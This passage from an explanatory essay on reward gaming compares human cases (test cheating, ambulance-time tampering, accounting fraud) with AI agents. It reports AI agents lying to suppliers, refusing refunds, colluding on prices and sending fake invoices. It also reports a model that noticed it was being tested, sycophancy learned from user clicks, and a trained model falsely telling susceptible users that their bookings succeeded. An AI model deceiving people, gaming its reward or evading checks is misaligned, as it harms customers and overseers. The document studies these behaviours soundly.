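| No unusual gain, suspicious answers | 16.6 | 7.8 | −8.8 |
| Large gain, ordinary answers | 20.6 | 21.1 | +0.5 |
| Chosen at random (reading and maths combined) | 14.5 | 12.2 | −2.3 |

The most suspicious classes lost more than a year's normal progress within a month. The control classes should have lost as much if pupils were simply trying less hard on a retest that didn't count. The maths results were less clear-cut. Scores fell by 10.7 points in the most suspicious classes and by 3.3 points in classes with large gains but ordinary answers.

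The school system investigated 29 classes and began disciplining staff. Jacob and Levitt knew of only one case of discipline for cheating on this test in the previous decade. If staff cheated in about 200 classes a year in that decade, the chance of punishment was roughly 1 in 2,000. A teacher who stood to lose $500,000 in future earnings would then face an average loss of $250. Retests raise the chance of punishment, but keeping the answer sheets away from the school's staff may be cheaper. Jacob and Levitt think safeguards like those for American college entrance tests would prevent much of this cheating at fairly low cost.

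### Ambulance times in England

In 2001 the government began rating each hospital trust in England's National Health Service (NHS) from zero to three stars, based largely on a few key targets. Ambulance services joined the scheme in 2002. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) reports that newspapers published the ratings and that six of the 12 chief executives whose hospitals got no stars in the first year lost their jobs. The organisations being rated supplied much of the data, and *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) notes that nobody audited it systematically.

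A key target required ambulance services to reach 75% of possibly life-threatening calls within eight minutes. In accurate records, the number of responses declines fairly smoothly from one minute to the next. Inspectors found that some services' records had a spike at eight minutes and too few responses just after it. They used the number of responses recorded between seven and eight minutes to predict the number between eight and nine, then compared the prediction with the records. Investigators use similar statistical tests on company accounts.

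The inspectors concluded that about a third of services had "corrected" late times by hand. One service had a spike at every minute, but only because staff had rounded the times. Exposure didn't always stop the practice. Wiltshire's service was among the worst offenders, and auditors later found that its control room staff had changed the times of nearly 600 of the most urgent calls between April 2005 and July 2006.

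### Gaming or tampering?

Changing a recorded time is tampering, but English managers had many other ways to improve their figures. Bevan and Hood compare these with how Soviet factory directors responded to production targets. The table sorts the main methods using the earlier definitions of gaming and tampering.

| Form | Example | Gaming or tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Ratchet effect: holding back so that next year's target stays easy | A Soviet director who could beat the plan by 25% stops at 5% | Gaming, because the reported output is true |
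| Threshold effect: doing just enough to pass | Ambulance services aimed for 75% and allegedly moved vehicles from the countryside to towns to reach it | Gaming, because the ambulances really arrived in time |
| Neglect of unmeasured work | A hospital cancelled follow-up eye appointments to see new patients sooner | Gaming, because the target left out follow-up appointments |
| Changed definitions | Ambulance staff downgraded the urgency of a call after arriving late | Tampering with the record |
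| Moved patients | Hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside the emergency department | Between the two |
| Temporary effort | Hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled operations during the period of measurement | Between the two |

The emergency department had to deal with patients within four hours of arrival, so staff held patients outside in ambulances until they were confident of meeting that limit. This is gaming if the target was meant to cover only time inside the building. If it was meant to cover the patient's whole wait at the hospital, the staff tampered with the event by delaying the official arrival.

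The hospital's temporary effort resembles Volkswagen's test software. Patients did get faster treatment during the measured period, but the hospital made that period unrepresentative of the rest of the year.

It can also be unclear whether tampering is intentional. Government auditors found in 2001 that nine NHS trusts had wrongly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. Some junior staff had just followed incorrect procedures, while other changes looked deliberate. This difference hardly matters for an agent in training, because training reinforces whatever raises the reward.

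The difference between gaming and tampering affects the remedy. An independent record-keeper can stop staff from rewriting times but not from neglecting whatever the target omits. Gaming can also do more harm. At least 25 patients lost their sight over two years because of the cancelled eye appointments, whereas changing an ambulance's recorded time doesn't delay the ambulance.

### How much of the improvement was real

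A patient survey gives a second measurement that hospitals don't control, as road tests did for Volkswagen's cars. In 2004–05, official figures showed hospitals dealing with 96% of emergency patients within four hours, but only 77% of patients in an independent survey reported being dealt with in that time. Manipulation may not explain the whole gap, since patients can misremember a wait or count time spent in an ambulance. The survey figure had been 69% two years earlier, which suggests that waits really did get shorter.

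Comparisons within the United Kingdom provide stronger evidence. Wales had the same eight-minute ambulance target as England but didn't publish star ratings. Its service missed the 75% target, which the Welsh government lowered to 65% and then to 60%. The service missed the 60% target too. In England, 3 of 32 services met the 75% target in 2000–01, and 26 of 31 met it in 2004–05. Inspectors estimated that even the largest "corrections" added no more than six percentage points to a service's result, while some services had improved by up to 20 points.

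Bevan and Hamblin are more worried about which calls counted. Some services put fewer than 10% of emergency calls in the most urgent category and others more than 50%, so services with the same result against the target could be doing very different work. They also doubt that meeting the target saved as many lives as the government had predicted, because recorded times may stop predicting survival once services game them. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control.

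For planned hospital treatment, England cut its maximum wait in stages from 18 months to six. Scotland kept a 12-month limit until 2003 and did not publish each hospital's results or threaten managers as England did. In *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care*, Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2008) compared how waits changed in the two countries. They estimate that the English policy took 13 days off the average wait and 55 days off the wait that only one patient in ten exceeded. Hospitals also admitted 11% more patients for planned treatment, and the researchers found no reduction in emergency care and no sign of worse care.

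English hospitals manipulated their waiting lists by removing some patients and suspending others, and time spent suspended didn't count towards the official wait. Propper and colleagues calculated waits from the date of the decision to admit a patient to the date of admission, so suspensions can't explain the shorter waits they found. But their data would miss anyone removed from a list and never treated, and the hospitals still supplied the dates.

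England was also spending more on health, but the estimates held up after adjustment for spending and staffing. A companion paper, *Did 'Targets and Terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008), found that comparisons with Scotland depended on whether published or unpublished data were used, but that with either source the policy reduced the share of people waiting a long time.

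### Rewarding part of a job

Ambulance times improved mostly where the ratings covered them. English services made almost no progress in reaching less urgent calls within eight minutes, which wasn't a target. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) explains why strong rewards for one part of a job can damage the rest. A teacher paid for test scores may spend less time on curiosity, reasoning and clear writing, which the test doesn't measure.

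Let *M* be the value of an extra hour on the measured task, and *N* the value of an extra hour on the unmeasured one. Let *x* be the number of unmeasured hours lost for each extra measured hour. Leaving out the worker's dislike of risk, the best reward for an extra measured hour is:

***M* − *xN***

Suppose an hour of test practice is worth $30 to the pupils and an hour of reasoning is worth $40. If test practice takes no time from reasoning, the best reward for an hour of practice is the full $30. If each hour of practice displaces half an hour of reasoning, the best reward falls to $10. If it displaces a whole hour, the reward would be −$10, which would mean paying teachers for lower scores. Teachers could easily produce those, so the school should pay a fixed salary instead.

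If the two tasks make each other easier, *x* is negative and the best reward is more than $30. The case for a fixed salary also depends on people doing some unrewarded work willingly. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that teachers would teach some reasoning without extra pay.

### Weak rewards for AI agents

A teacher has limited hours, but a developer can run an agent for longer or start more copies. If two tasks compete only for time, *x* may be close to zero for an agent, so there is less reason to weaken the reward. The tasks compete again if the developer limits the agent's computing budget.

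Extra computing cannot resolve some conflicts. An exaggerated advertisement may attract more clicks and mislead more buyers, and the same sentence cannot be both exaggerated and accurate. In such cases *x* can be large however much the agent works.

A fixed salary has no useful equivalent in reinforcement learning. If every attempt earns the same reward, training doesn't favour any behaviour over another. Shrinking all the rewards proportionally doesn't help either, because the same behaviour still earns the most. The developer has to reduce the weight of the measured task relative to something else in the score.

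Suppose an agent answers customer complaints and earns points for speed and for quality, which a person reviews. A rushed reply earns 10 for speed and 2 for quality, and a careful one earns 6 and 5, so the rushed reply wins by 12 to 11. Halving all the points keeps the rushed reply ahead, by 6 to 5.5, but halving only the speed points puts the careful reply ahead, by 8 to 7. The developer therefore needs at least a rough judgement of the work that the speed score doesn't measure. Without one, only the agent's earlier training keeps it careful, and training for speed may erode that.

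Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another, so that strong rewards for the first don't draw effort from the second. This is easier with AI agents than with teachers, because a developer can train separate agents for separate tasks. But it works only when the tasks can be separated, and a developer can't make one agent responsible for answering a complaint quickly and another for answering the same complaint carefully.

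It is usually easier to have someone other than the agent keep the record, preferably someone who doesn't benefit from a high score. An agent that both answers complaints and marks them as resolved is like a Chicago teacher with the answer sheets. Bevan and Hood point out that Soviet supervisors often knowingly allowed gaming because their own success depended on the same figures as the factories'. A development team that needs its agent's score to rise may be just as reluctant to check it. Bevan and Hood suggest unpredictable inspections, which for an agent could mean having outsiders ask a random sample of customers whether their complaints were resolved.

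## Profit: company accounts and the detection of fraud

Companies keep the accounts by which investors judge them, much as Chicago's teachers handled the answer sheets. Accountants calculate profit from sales and costs, and a sale can count before the customer has paid for it. A bank balance is harder to fake than profit, because customers have to hand over money and a bank counts it.

In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven AI models each had $300, a computer and instructions to make as much money as possible in 72 hours. One model, Qwen 3.8, sent so many emails that its email providers blocked it. It then sent strangers invoices totalling $12,431 for work it had never done. Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices, and none of the seven models had any revenue. A reward based on invoiced sales would have given Qwen a high score, while one based on money received would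 have given it nothing. But some people pay invoices without checking them, and if a few of these strangers had paid, Qwen would have been rewarded for the false invoices under either measure.

### Three routes to false profit

The most obvious way to inflate profit is to falsify the accounts. Over five quarters in 2001 and 2002, the American telephone company WorldCom recorded about $3.8 billion of ordinary running costs as investments. Accountants spread the cost of an investment over several years, so most of the $3.8 billion was not deducted from profit in the year WorldCom spent it.

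An agent can also make real profit by deceiving customers, refusing refunds they are owed, or agreeing with competitors to keep prices high. The books are accurate, so an auditor has nothing to correct. Under the earlier definitions this is gaming, because profit leaves out the harm to customers.

A business can also push its costs onto later years or other people. A manager who skips maintenance raises this year's reported profit but leaves a larger bill for next year. In a 2005 survey of 401 financial executives by Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, about 80% said they would cut spending on things like research, advertising and maintenance to meet an earnings target. Unlike WorldCom, which moved costs to later years only on paper, these executives would actually spend less.

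Only false books corrupt the record. Better auditing can therefore make profit more truthful without making it a better thing to reward.

Bottleneck Labs' agents shifted costs without trying to. They spent about $360 on transactions, while running the models cost about $2,800. An agent scored on its own bank account would have no reason to reduce the cost of running the model, because its developer pays that bill.

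### How much fraud nobody finds

Economists can't count undiscovered frauds directly, but the collapse of the auditor Arthur Andersen gave them a way to estimate how many there are. Andersen had audited Enron, an energy company that went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding its debts. As Andersen collapsed, its other clients had to find new auditors, who had good reason to distrust the old accounts. Investors, journalists and regulators also examined those companies more closely.

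Dyck, Morse and Zingales, in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, used this extra scrutiny to estimate how many frauds normally come to light. Let *F* be the share of companies committing fraud and *d* the chance that a fraud comes to light in normal times. The share of companies caught is then *F* × *d*. For Andersen's former clients it is *F* × *d*ₐ, where *d*ₐ is the higher chance of detection after the collapse. Dividing one by the other removes the unknown *F*:

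***d* = *d*ₐ × (share caught normally / share caught among former Andersen clients)**

Suppose 3% of ordinary companies and 9% of former Andersen clients are caught committing fraud. If the extra scrutiny of the Andersen clients exposed every fraud, so that *d*ₐ was 1, the normal chance of detection would be 3/9, or one third. If some of those clients' frauds still went undetected, it would be lower.

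Dyck and colleagues also found that about one third of corporate frauds are detected. In a typical year, about 3% of American companies are caught misreporting, according to Eurasia Review's *Two Out Of Three Corporate Frauds Go Undetected*, so roughly 10% of large public companies are committing securities fraud at any time (95% confidence interval: 7% to 14%). The study's estimate for material misstatements of accounts, a broader category, is 41%, according to Starling Insights' *How Common is Corporate Fraud?* (2023).

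The method assumes that Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies. If they were more dishonest, some of their extra exposures came from extra fraud, and the normal chance of detection is higher than one third. A 2004 study by Eisenberg and Macey gives the assumption some support, even though Enron and WorldCom were both clients. It found that Andersen's large clients were not significantly more likely to correct their published accounts than large clients of other big auditors.

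Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008) followed 2,206 people whom American authorities had held responsible for false accounts, and found that 93% lost their jobs. If an executive would lose the equivalent of $15 million and has a one-in-three chance of getting caught, the expected cost of tampering is $5 million. That would deter most people from fixing a tennis match, but a good set of results can raise the value of an executive's shares by more than that.

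Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied reported frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They found that employees, journalists and industry regulators mattered more in exposing fraud than investors, auditors or the Securities and Exchange Commission. At WorldCom, for example, the false entries were found by internal auditors, who were employees. People were more likely to report fraud when they had access to information or could earn a reward for reporting it. A company that hands its bookkeeping to a single AI agent may therefore lose its best chance of detecting fraud, unless someone reads the agent's logs.

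### Screening the accounts with Beneish's score

Investigators can't examine every company closely, so they use statistics to choose where to look. Beneish (1999), in *The Detection of Earnings Manipulation*, compared 74 companies known to have manipulated their profits with more than 2,000 others, and combined eight ratios into a score:

*M* = −4.84 + 0.92 × receivables + 0.528 × margin + 0.404 × asset quality + 0.892 × sales growth + 0.115 × depreciation − 0.172 × overheads − 0.327 × debt + 4.679 × accruals

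Receivables are what customers owe. The first seven ratios compare this year's accounts with last year's and equal 1 if nothing has changed. Accruals are the part of profit that has not arrived as cash, divided by total assets. A company scores −2.48 if nothing has changed and all its profit has arrived as cash. Under one of the several cut-offs Beneish considered, a score above −1.89 is suspicious.

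Take a company with $100 million in sales, $60 million in production costs and $30 million in overheads, which leaves $10 million in profit. Its customers owe it $10 million, and it has $100 million in assets. The next year's business is identical, but on the last day the company invents $10 million in unpaid sales. Receivables double to $20 million while sales rise by only a tenth, so the receivables ratio is:

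(20 / 110) / (10 / 100) = 1.82

Accruals rise from zero to 10/110, or 0.09. These two changes cause nearly all of the score's increase from −2.48 to −1.27. The table compares this clumsy fraud with two more careful ones.

| What the company does | Reported profit | Score | Suspicious? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports honestly | $10 million | −2.48 | No |
| Invents $10 million in unpaid sales | $20 million | −1.27 | Yes |
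| Invents $4 million in unpaid sales | $14 million | −1.97 | No |
| Invents $10 million in sales and pays for them with its own money | $20 million | −2.53 | No |

In the last row, the company pays a partner $10 million for worthless equipment, and the partner uses that money to pay the company for goods that don't exist. No bill is left unpaid, and the company scores slightly better than it would have honestly. This is the most direct evidence that a company can fake profit even when the money arrives. A reward based on the company's bank balance would not rise, since the same $10 million went out and came back. The partner also knows about the fraud, and the company will eventually have to admit that the equipment is worthless.

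Beneish's formula has been public since 1999, so a fraudster can run it on draft accounts and adjust them until they pass. The score then limits the size of a simple fraud, but the third row shows that accounts can still pass with reported profit 40% too high. An agent doing the bookkeeping wouldn't need to know the formula, because if each suspicious score lowered its reward, training would reinforce whatever entries kept the score down, including false ones. A check is harder to evade if it uses evidence from outside the books, such as customers' confirmation that they owe the money.

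### Why most flagged companies are innocent

At the −1.89 cut-off, Beneish's score flagged 76% of the known manipulators and 17.5% of the other companies. Because most companies are honest, even a modest error rate produces many false alarms, so a flag is weaker grounds for action than these rates suggest. The table applies them to 1,000 companies.

| Share committing fraud | Guilty companies flagged | Innocent companies flagged | Share of flagged companies that are guilty |
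|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 76 | 158 | 33% |
| 3% | 23 | 170 | 12% |
| 1% | 8 | 173 | 4% |

Even if 10% of companies commit fraud, as Dyck and colleagues estimate, two out of three flagged companies would be innocent. The real figures may be worse, because Beneish could test the score only on manipulators who had been caught, and better-hidden frauds are probably harder to flag.

A flag is therefore a reason to look more closely, since a developer who cut an agent's reward after every flag would mostly penalise honest bookkeeping. If a second check had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently of the first, about 58 guilty and 28 innocent companies would fail both, so about two thirds of the companies flagged twice would be guilty. Two formulas that use the same false accounts are unlikely to be independent, but a check against bank statements might be.

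### AI agents with a vending machine

*Vending-Bench 2*, from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, measures how agents behave when profit is their only goal. An agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year, finding suppliers, negotiating by email, setting prices and dealing with complaints. The agent is told it will be "judged solely on" its final bank balance. It can't falsify that balance, because the simulation keeps it, but it can still earn money dishonestly or leave costs to others.

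Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives the average balances from September and the misconduct that researchers found. The cartels formed in separate games in which several agents ran competing machines.

| Model | Average final balance | Recorded conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for, sold stock it had promised to withdraw |
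| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six competitive games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, hid duplicate shipments, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but rejected collusion about thirty times |

Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning showed it had made the number up. In one run, Opus 5.5 told a new supplier that it paid $1.00 for a soda that actually cost it $1.35. The supplier matched the invented price, which saved the agent 26% on each can. An earlier model, Opus 4.6, got a 40% discount by falsely claiming to buy from only one supplier, according to Claude World. Opus 4.6 also wrote in its end-of-year notes that not paying refunds had saved it "hundreds of dollars", which would be a few percent of its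 average balance of about $8,000.

Each of these tricks raised the balance, but the most honest model in the table made the most money. Comparing models can't isolate the effect of lying, because they also differ in skill. For example, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* describes a model that behaved better than earlier Claude models and earned less, but that model also had more trouble managing its memory. A clean test would run the same model with and without permission to lie. The suppliers are also simulated, and a real supplier might ask to see the rival's quote.

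The cartels were not reliably profitable either. *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026) describes a game in which the agents were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle and GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals to charge at least $2.15. It then charged $2.14, and Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. Opus 5 also broke agreements. TechFeed reports that it broke 11, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for the third agent, Kimi K3.

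By November, Gemini 4 Carbon was first with $16,484 and Claude Fable 5.2 was twelfth with $9,628, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). Fable 5.2 recognised the test and remembered reading the paper about it. It suspected that failed suppliers and customer complaints were traps, placed small orders, and paid 40% more than it needed to for the same goods. An agent that knows it is being tested may behave better or worse than it would with real customers, so its balance and honesty in the test do not reliably predict its conduct elsewhere.

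The balance also leaves out the cost of running the agent. A simulated year costs $810 in fees with GPT-6 Astra and $104 with GPT-6 Sol. Subtracting those fees would shrink Astra's lead from $1,087 to $381.

### Real shops and real losses

Agents have done much worse with real customers. In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025. The shop's net worth fell from about $1,000 to below $800. The agent sold metal cubes for less than it had paid and gave discounts to employees who asked for them. Later versions of the shop, with newer models and better tools, mostly stopped losing money. Most of the exploitation in these shops was by people taking advantage of the agent.

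In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, published in December 2026, three of the strongest models each started five online businesses with real money. All 15 businesses lost money, and they made 12 sales in total. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first with an average loss of $89 per business and no sales. Claude Fable 5.2's businesses made 11 sales but lost an average of $203. Faisal (2026) notes in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that the businesses ran for only 77 hours, and most new businesses lose money at first. An agent that did nothing would have beaten all 15, so over such a short period, a reward for profit would teach an agent to spend as little as possible.

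Losses may also push agents towards misconduct. Under the rule for when tampering is worthwhile, a low chance of honest success makes dishonest methods more attractive. Qwen sent its false invoices after its emails had failed to bring in any money. *Claude Coke* (Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues, 2026) simulated small businesses run by AI agents, and many of the businesses went bankrupt. It found that financial pressure changed which tools the agents chose, and that the available ways to relieve it were often harmful, such as dark web activities.

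### Cartels that agents learn in training

The vending-machine agents got their instructions in words, so their misconduct doesn't show what training on profit would teach. Tran and Yu tested this in October in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026). They used reinforcement learning to train small language models to set prices against one rival in a simulated market, to see whether the agents would learn to run a cartel, in which sellers keep prices high and punish anyone who undercuts the rest.

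The agents learned to price differently depending on their rival. Agents that trained against copies of themselves settled near the competitive price. Agents whose rival always copied their last price learned to keep prices high, because the rival would soon match any cut. Agents whose rival undercut them about half the time learned to match its cuts.

Tran and Yu then paired each trained agent with its own copy. Agents from the second and third groups charged about twice their costs and earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit. To tell the two groups apart, Tran and Yu copied each running market and forced one agent to cut its price by 10%. Agents that had trained against the copying rival did not respond, and the cut was profitable. In the main run with agents trained against the cheating rival, the other agent matched the cut in full, which made it unprofitable. These agents were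 enforcing a cartel without having been taught to, but only four of nine training runs produced this result, two of them narrowly.

A costly price war would have stopped the cheating rival, but no language model learned to start one unaided. In each run, the agents tried it only 5 to 23 times in about 40,000 opportunities. When Tran and Yu forced a price war in one of every ten responses, the main model learned the strategy in every run. Training could reinforce it only once the agents had tried it often enough, as with the planted tricks in Lyu and colleagues' experiment.

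The models were small, the market had two sellers, and the rivals followed simple scripts, so the study can't show how often larger agents would collude. It does show that a reward for profit can produce high prices without a false accounting entry or an agreement between the sellers. An investigator would find no incriminating emails, but the developer can test for collusion by copying its agent, forcing one copy to cut its price, and watching how the other responds.

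## What people say: ratings, reviews and news reports

An agent whose reward depends on people's opinions or reports can influence that reward with almost no effort. A well-chosen sentence may be enough to change what a person says, and writing sentences is routine for a language model. Faking a company's profit, by comparison, takes false accounts or somebody's money.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

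On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to make impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on April 28.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes part of a model's sycophancy, its tendency to flatter and agree, to a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Other changes affected the model's use of memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It called this an early assessment and didn't separate the effect of the clicks from that of the other changes.

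Before the launch, OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and went by the users' reactions. The trial was a poor check because flattery could raise users' approval in it, just as it could raise the clicks used in training. OpenAI said in its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

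When ratings are the reward, the user is the measuring instrument. Flattery is closer to gaming than to tampering, because a user who enjoys it and clicks thumbs-up is reporting a real reaction. The click doesn't measure whether the advice was good. But a model that claims to have booked a flight when the booking failed is tampering with the instrument, because it gets the user to approve of something that never happened.

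### Learning which users to deceive

A model had already learned to tell that lie in an experiment published five months before the GPT-4o update. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models simulating users. In one setting, the model tried to make a booking and got an error message that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give a thumbs-down when the model admitted the error, and it learned to say the booking had succeeded. In other settings, it learned to encourage drug use and theft, and to agree with extreme political opinions.

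At first, all simulated users gave feedback the model could exploit. Williams and colleagues then changed the therapy setting so that only 2% of users rewarded encouragement of harmful behaviour and the rest rewarded good advice. The model learned to identify the 2% from their background information and gave harmful advice only to them.

Training on user approval favours a model that gives harmful replies only to susceptible users. Suppose 2% of users are susceptible and approve only of harmful replies, while everyone else approves only of good ones. A model that gives everyone good replies gets approval 98% of the time. A model that can tell the groups apart and gives each the replies it approves of gets approval every time. The gain is only two percentage points, so a developer who watched the average approval rate would see little change. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity also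 did not detect the problem, as the model's scores were about the same as before training.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Adding safety examples did little to reduce the harmful advice, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. Using another model to filter out bad conversations worked better, but the model still deceived users in the booking setting. It stopped lying about bookings and instead tried to talk users out of making them, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

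The experiment used only simulated users, which the researchers designed to be exploitable. It shows that an AI can learn during training to find susceptible people if they exist, but not how many there are. In the main runs, the susceptible users' descriptions implied that they were gullible, but the results held when the researchers removed that cue.

### What happened with real users

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe later work at Meta, where they trained a model partly on real users' heart reactions to the company's chatbot. Users put a heart on only about 0.1% of messages, so the researchers trained a second model to predict which replies would get one. They used its predictions as a reward, alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety.

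In a live trial, the version of the model with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them. If the starting rate was 0.1%, that is about one extra heart for every 3,600 messages. The model also became bubblier, and its helpfulness and safety scores fell. When the researchers optimized too strongly for hearts, the model began closing its replies with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!"

Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) developed 15 versions of the model behind Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They report in *CharacterFlywheel* that people often click thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot is thanking them or wishing them good night, but seldom when it asks a useful clarifying question. A model that predicts clicks therefore gives higher scores to flattery and long answers than to questions. Nie and colleagues used these predictions only to help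 choose training examples, not as a direct reward.

Nie and colleagues' main reward came from models trained on the preferences of paid reviewers, and it failed in a different way. For version 12, a reward model trained on users' conversations scored the new replies higher 70.7% of the time, above the usual 50% to 65%. But in a live trial, the depth of users' engagement fell by 2.9%. The chatbot had learned to write replies that scored well but didn't please users. Predicting people's reactions adds a step to the measurement, and training can exploit the predictor even if nobody deceives a user. The team now aims to keep the rate at which the reward model favors new replies below 65%.

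Penalising all the warmth and agreement that win approval could also make a model worse at disagreeing with people. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) found that replies to requests for moral advice that scored as more socially sycophantic also scored as more receptive. Psychologists have found that receptiveness improves conversations between people who disagree.

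### Training for sales, votes and engagement

People also show approval by buying or voting. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches for Amazon products, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news stories. For each text, an audience of 20 simulated people chose between two versions, and training reinforced the more popular one. The table gives the results for a training method in which the models also learned to predict the audience's comments. Another language model judged which texts contained false claims.

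| Setting | Model | Contests won against the untrained version | False claims before training | False claims after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% of texts | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

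False claims became more common in five of the six cases, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. One trained model described a watch case as soft silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. Another gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 instead of 78. In the sixth case, Llama's social media posts became more popular and more accurate.

The study's best-known figure, a 188.6% increase in disinformation on social media, comes from Qwen, whose share of posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. For sales and elections, the paper's summary reports the gain from one model or training method alongside the rise in false claims from another, so the table better shows how gains and false claims are related.

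Lying explains little of Llama's improvement in sales. The share of its pitches containing false claims rose by 0.3 percentage points, while its win rate rose by 5.9 points. The extra false claims could account for only 0.3 of those points, even if each one turned a loss into a win. Most of the gain must have come from something else, such as livelier writing, so penalising false claims might reduce sales only slightly. By the same calculation, lying could explain more of the gain from Qwen's social media posts, up to 3.1 of the 7.5 points.

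The audience was simulated, but El and Zou also asked people to compare Llama's sales pitches from before and after training. These people preferred the trained version in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), which is close to the simulated result.

As with Meta's advertisements, a dishonest pitch that wins a real sale is gaming, while paying someone to buy the product would be tampering.

### The price of a fake review

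Amazon sellers have long paid for good reviews. For *The Market for Fake Reviews* (2021), He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio sent research assistants into private Facebook groups where sellers recruit reviewers, and followed about 1,500 products between October 2019 and June 2020. The reviewer buys the product on Amazon and gives it five stars, then the seller refunds the price through PayPal. For about 15% of the products, the seller also paid a commission, which averaged $6.24.

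The refund costs the seller less than its full amount, because Amazon passes most of the reviewer's payment on to the seller. The products sell for $33 on average. If a $33 product costs $10 to make and deliver, and Amazon keeps $5 of the price, a review costs the seller about $15, plus any commission and payment fees.

How many reviews a seller needs depends on how many honest ones there are. If a site displays a simple average, raising it from *a* to *t* stars when there are already *N* reviews takes this many five-star reviews:

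***N* × (*t* − *a*) / (5 − *t*)**

Raising a product with 45 reviews from an average of 4.3 stars to 4.5 takes 18 fake five-star reviews, which cost about $270. For a product with 1,000 reviews, the same increase takes 400 fake reviews and costs about $6,000. A large number of honest reviews makes a rating more expensive to manipulate, much as a deep market does for a price.

Around the start of a campaign, the average rating in a product's new reviews rose from 4.3 to 4.5 stars, and weekly sales rose from about 16 units to 20. Some of the extra sales were the reviewers' own purchases, but He and colleagues used a temporary change in Amazon's policy on deleting reviews to show that manipulated ratings cause a large increase in sales. After the campaigns ended, the share of one-star reviews rose by about 70%, which suggests that many of the products were poor.

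Amazon eventually deleted about 43% of the reviews for these products, compared with 23% for similar products whose sellers weren't seen buying reviews. But half of the deleted reviews had been up for at least 53 days, while half of the campaigns lasted six days or less. An agent rewarded on this month's rating would usually have collected its reward before the deletions. Platforms also have limited reasons to police fake reviews, according to *Misinformation and Mistrust* (Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li, 2025), even though its model suggests that these reviews shift sales to dishonest sellers and ultimately harm the platform.

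Reactions that don't require a purchase are far cheaper. The Cambridge Online Trust & Safety Index, which tracks the market for fake accounts, cites a finding that €10 buys 10,000 likes or 200 comments. Verifying a fake Amazon account by text message costs about $0.12, according to The Star's *How much does an army of bots cost?* (2025). But the account can't post a review marked as a verified purchase until somebody buys something with it, and meeting this requirement accounts for most of the $15.

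Sellers in the Facebook groups wanted American reviewers with a history of past reviews, because Amazon is more likely to filter out bots and reviews in poor English. A language model can write a convincing review for a fraction of a cent, so fluent English no longer indicates a real customer. The agent would still need accounts and purchases, and a developer can see both in its spending. The law may deter the developer more than the agent. UCLA Anderson Review reports that since October 2024, American regulators have been able to fine buyers of fake reviews almost $52,000 per violation.

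### A missile report and a $14 million bet

On March 10, 2026, an Iranian missile hit open ground near the Israeli city of Beit Shemesh. Emanuel Fabian, military correspondent of The Times of Israel, reported the impact in a short item on the paper's live blog. He didn't know that people had bet more than $14 million on a Polymarket contract about whether Iran would strike Israel that day. Under the contract's rules, a missile that Israel intercepted didn't count, even if pieces of it landed and did damage. Anyone who had bet against a strike would gain if Fabian changed "missile" to "interceptor fragment".

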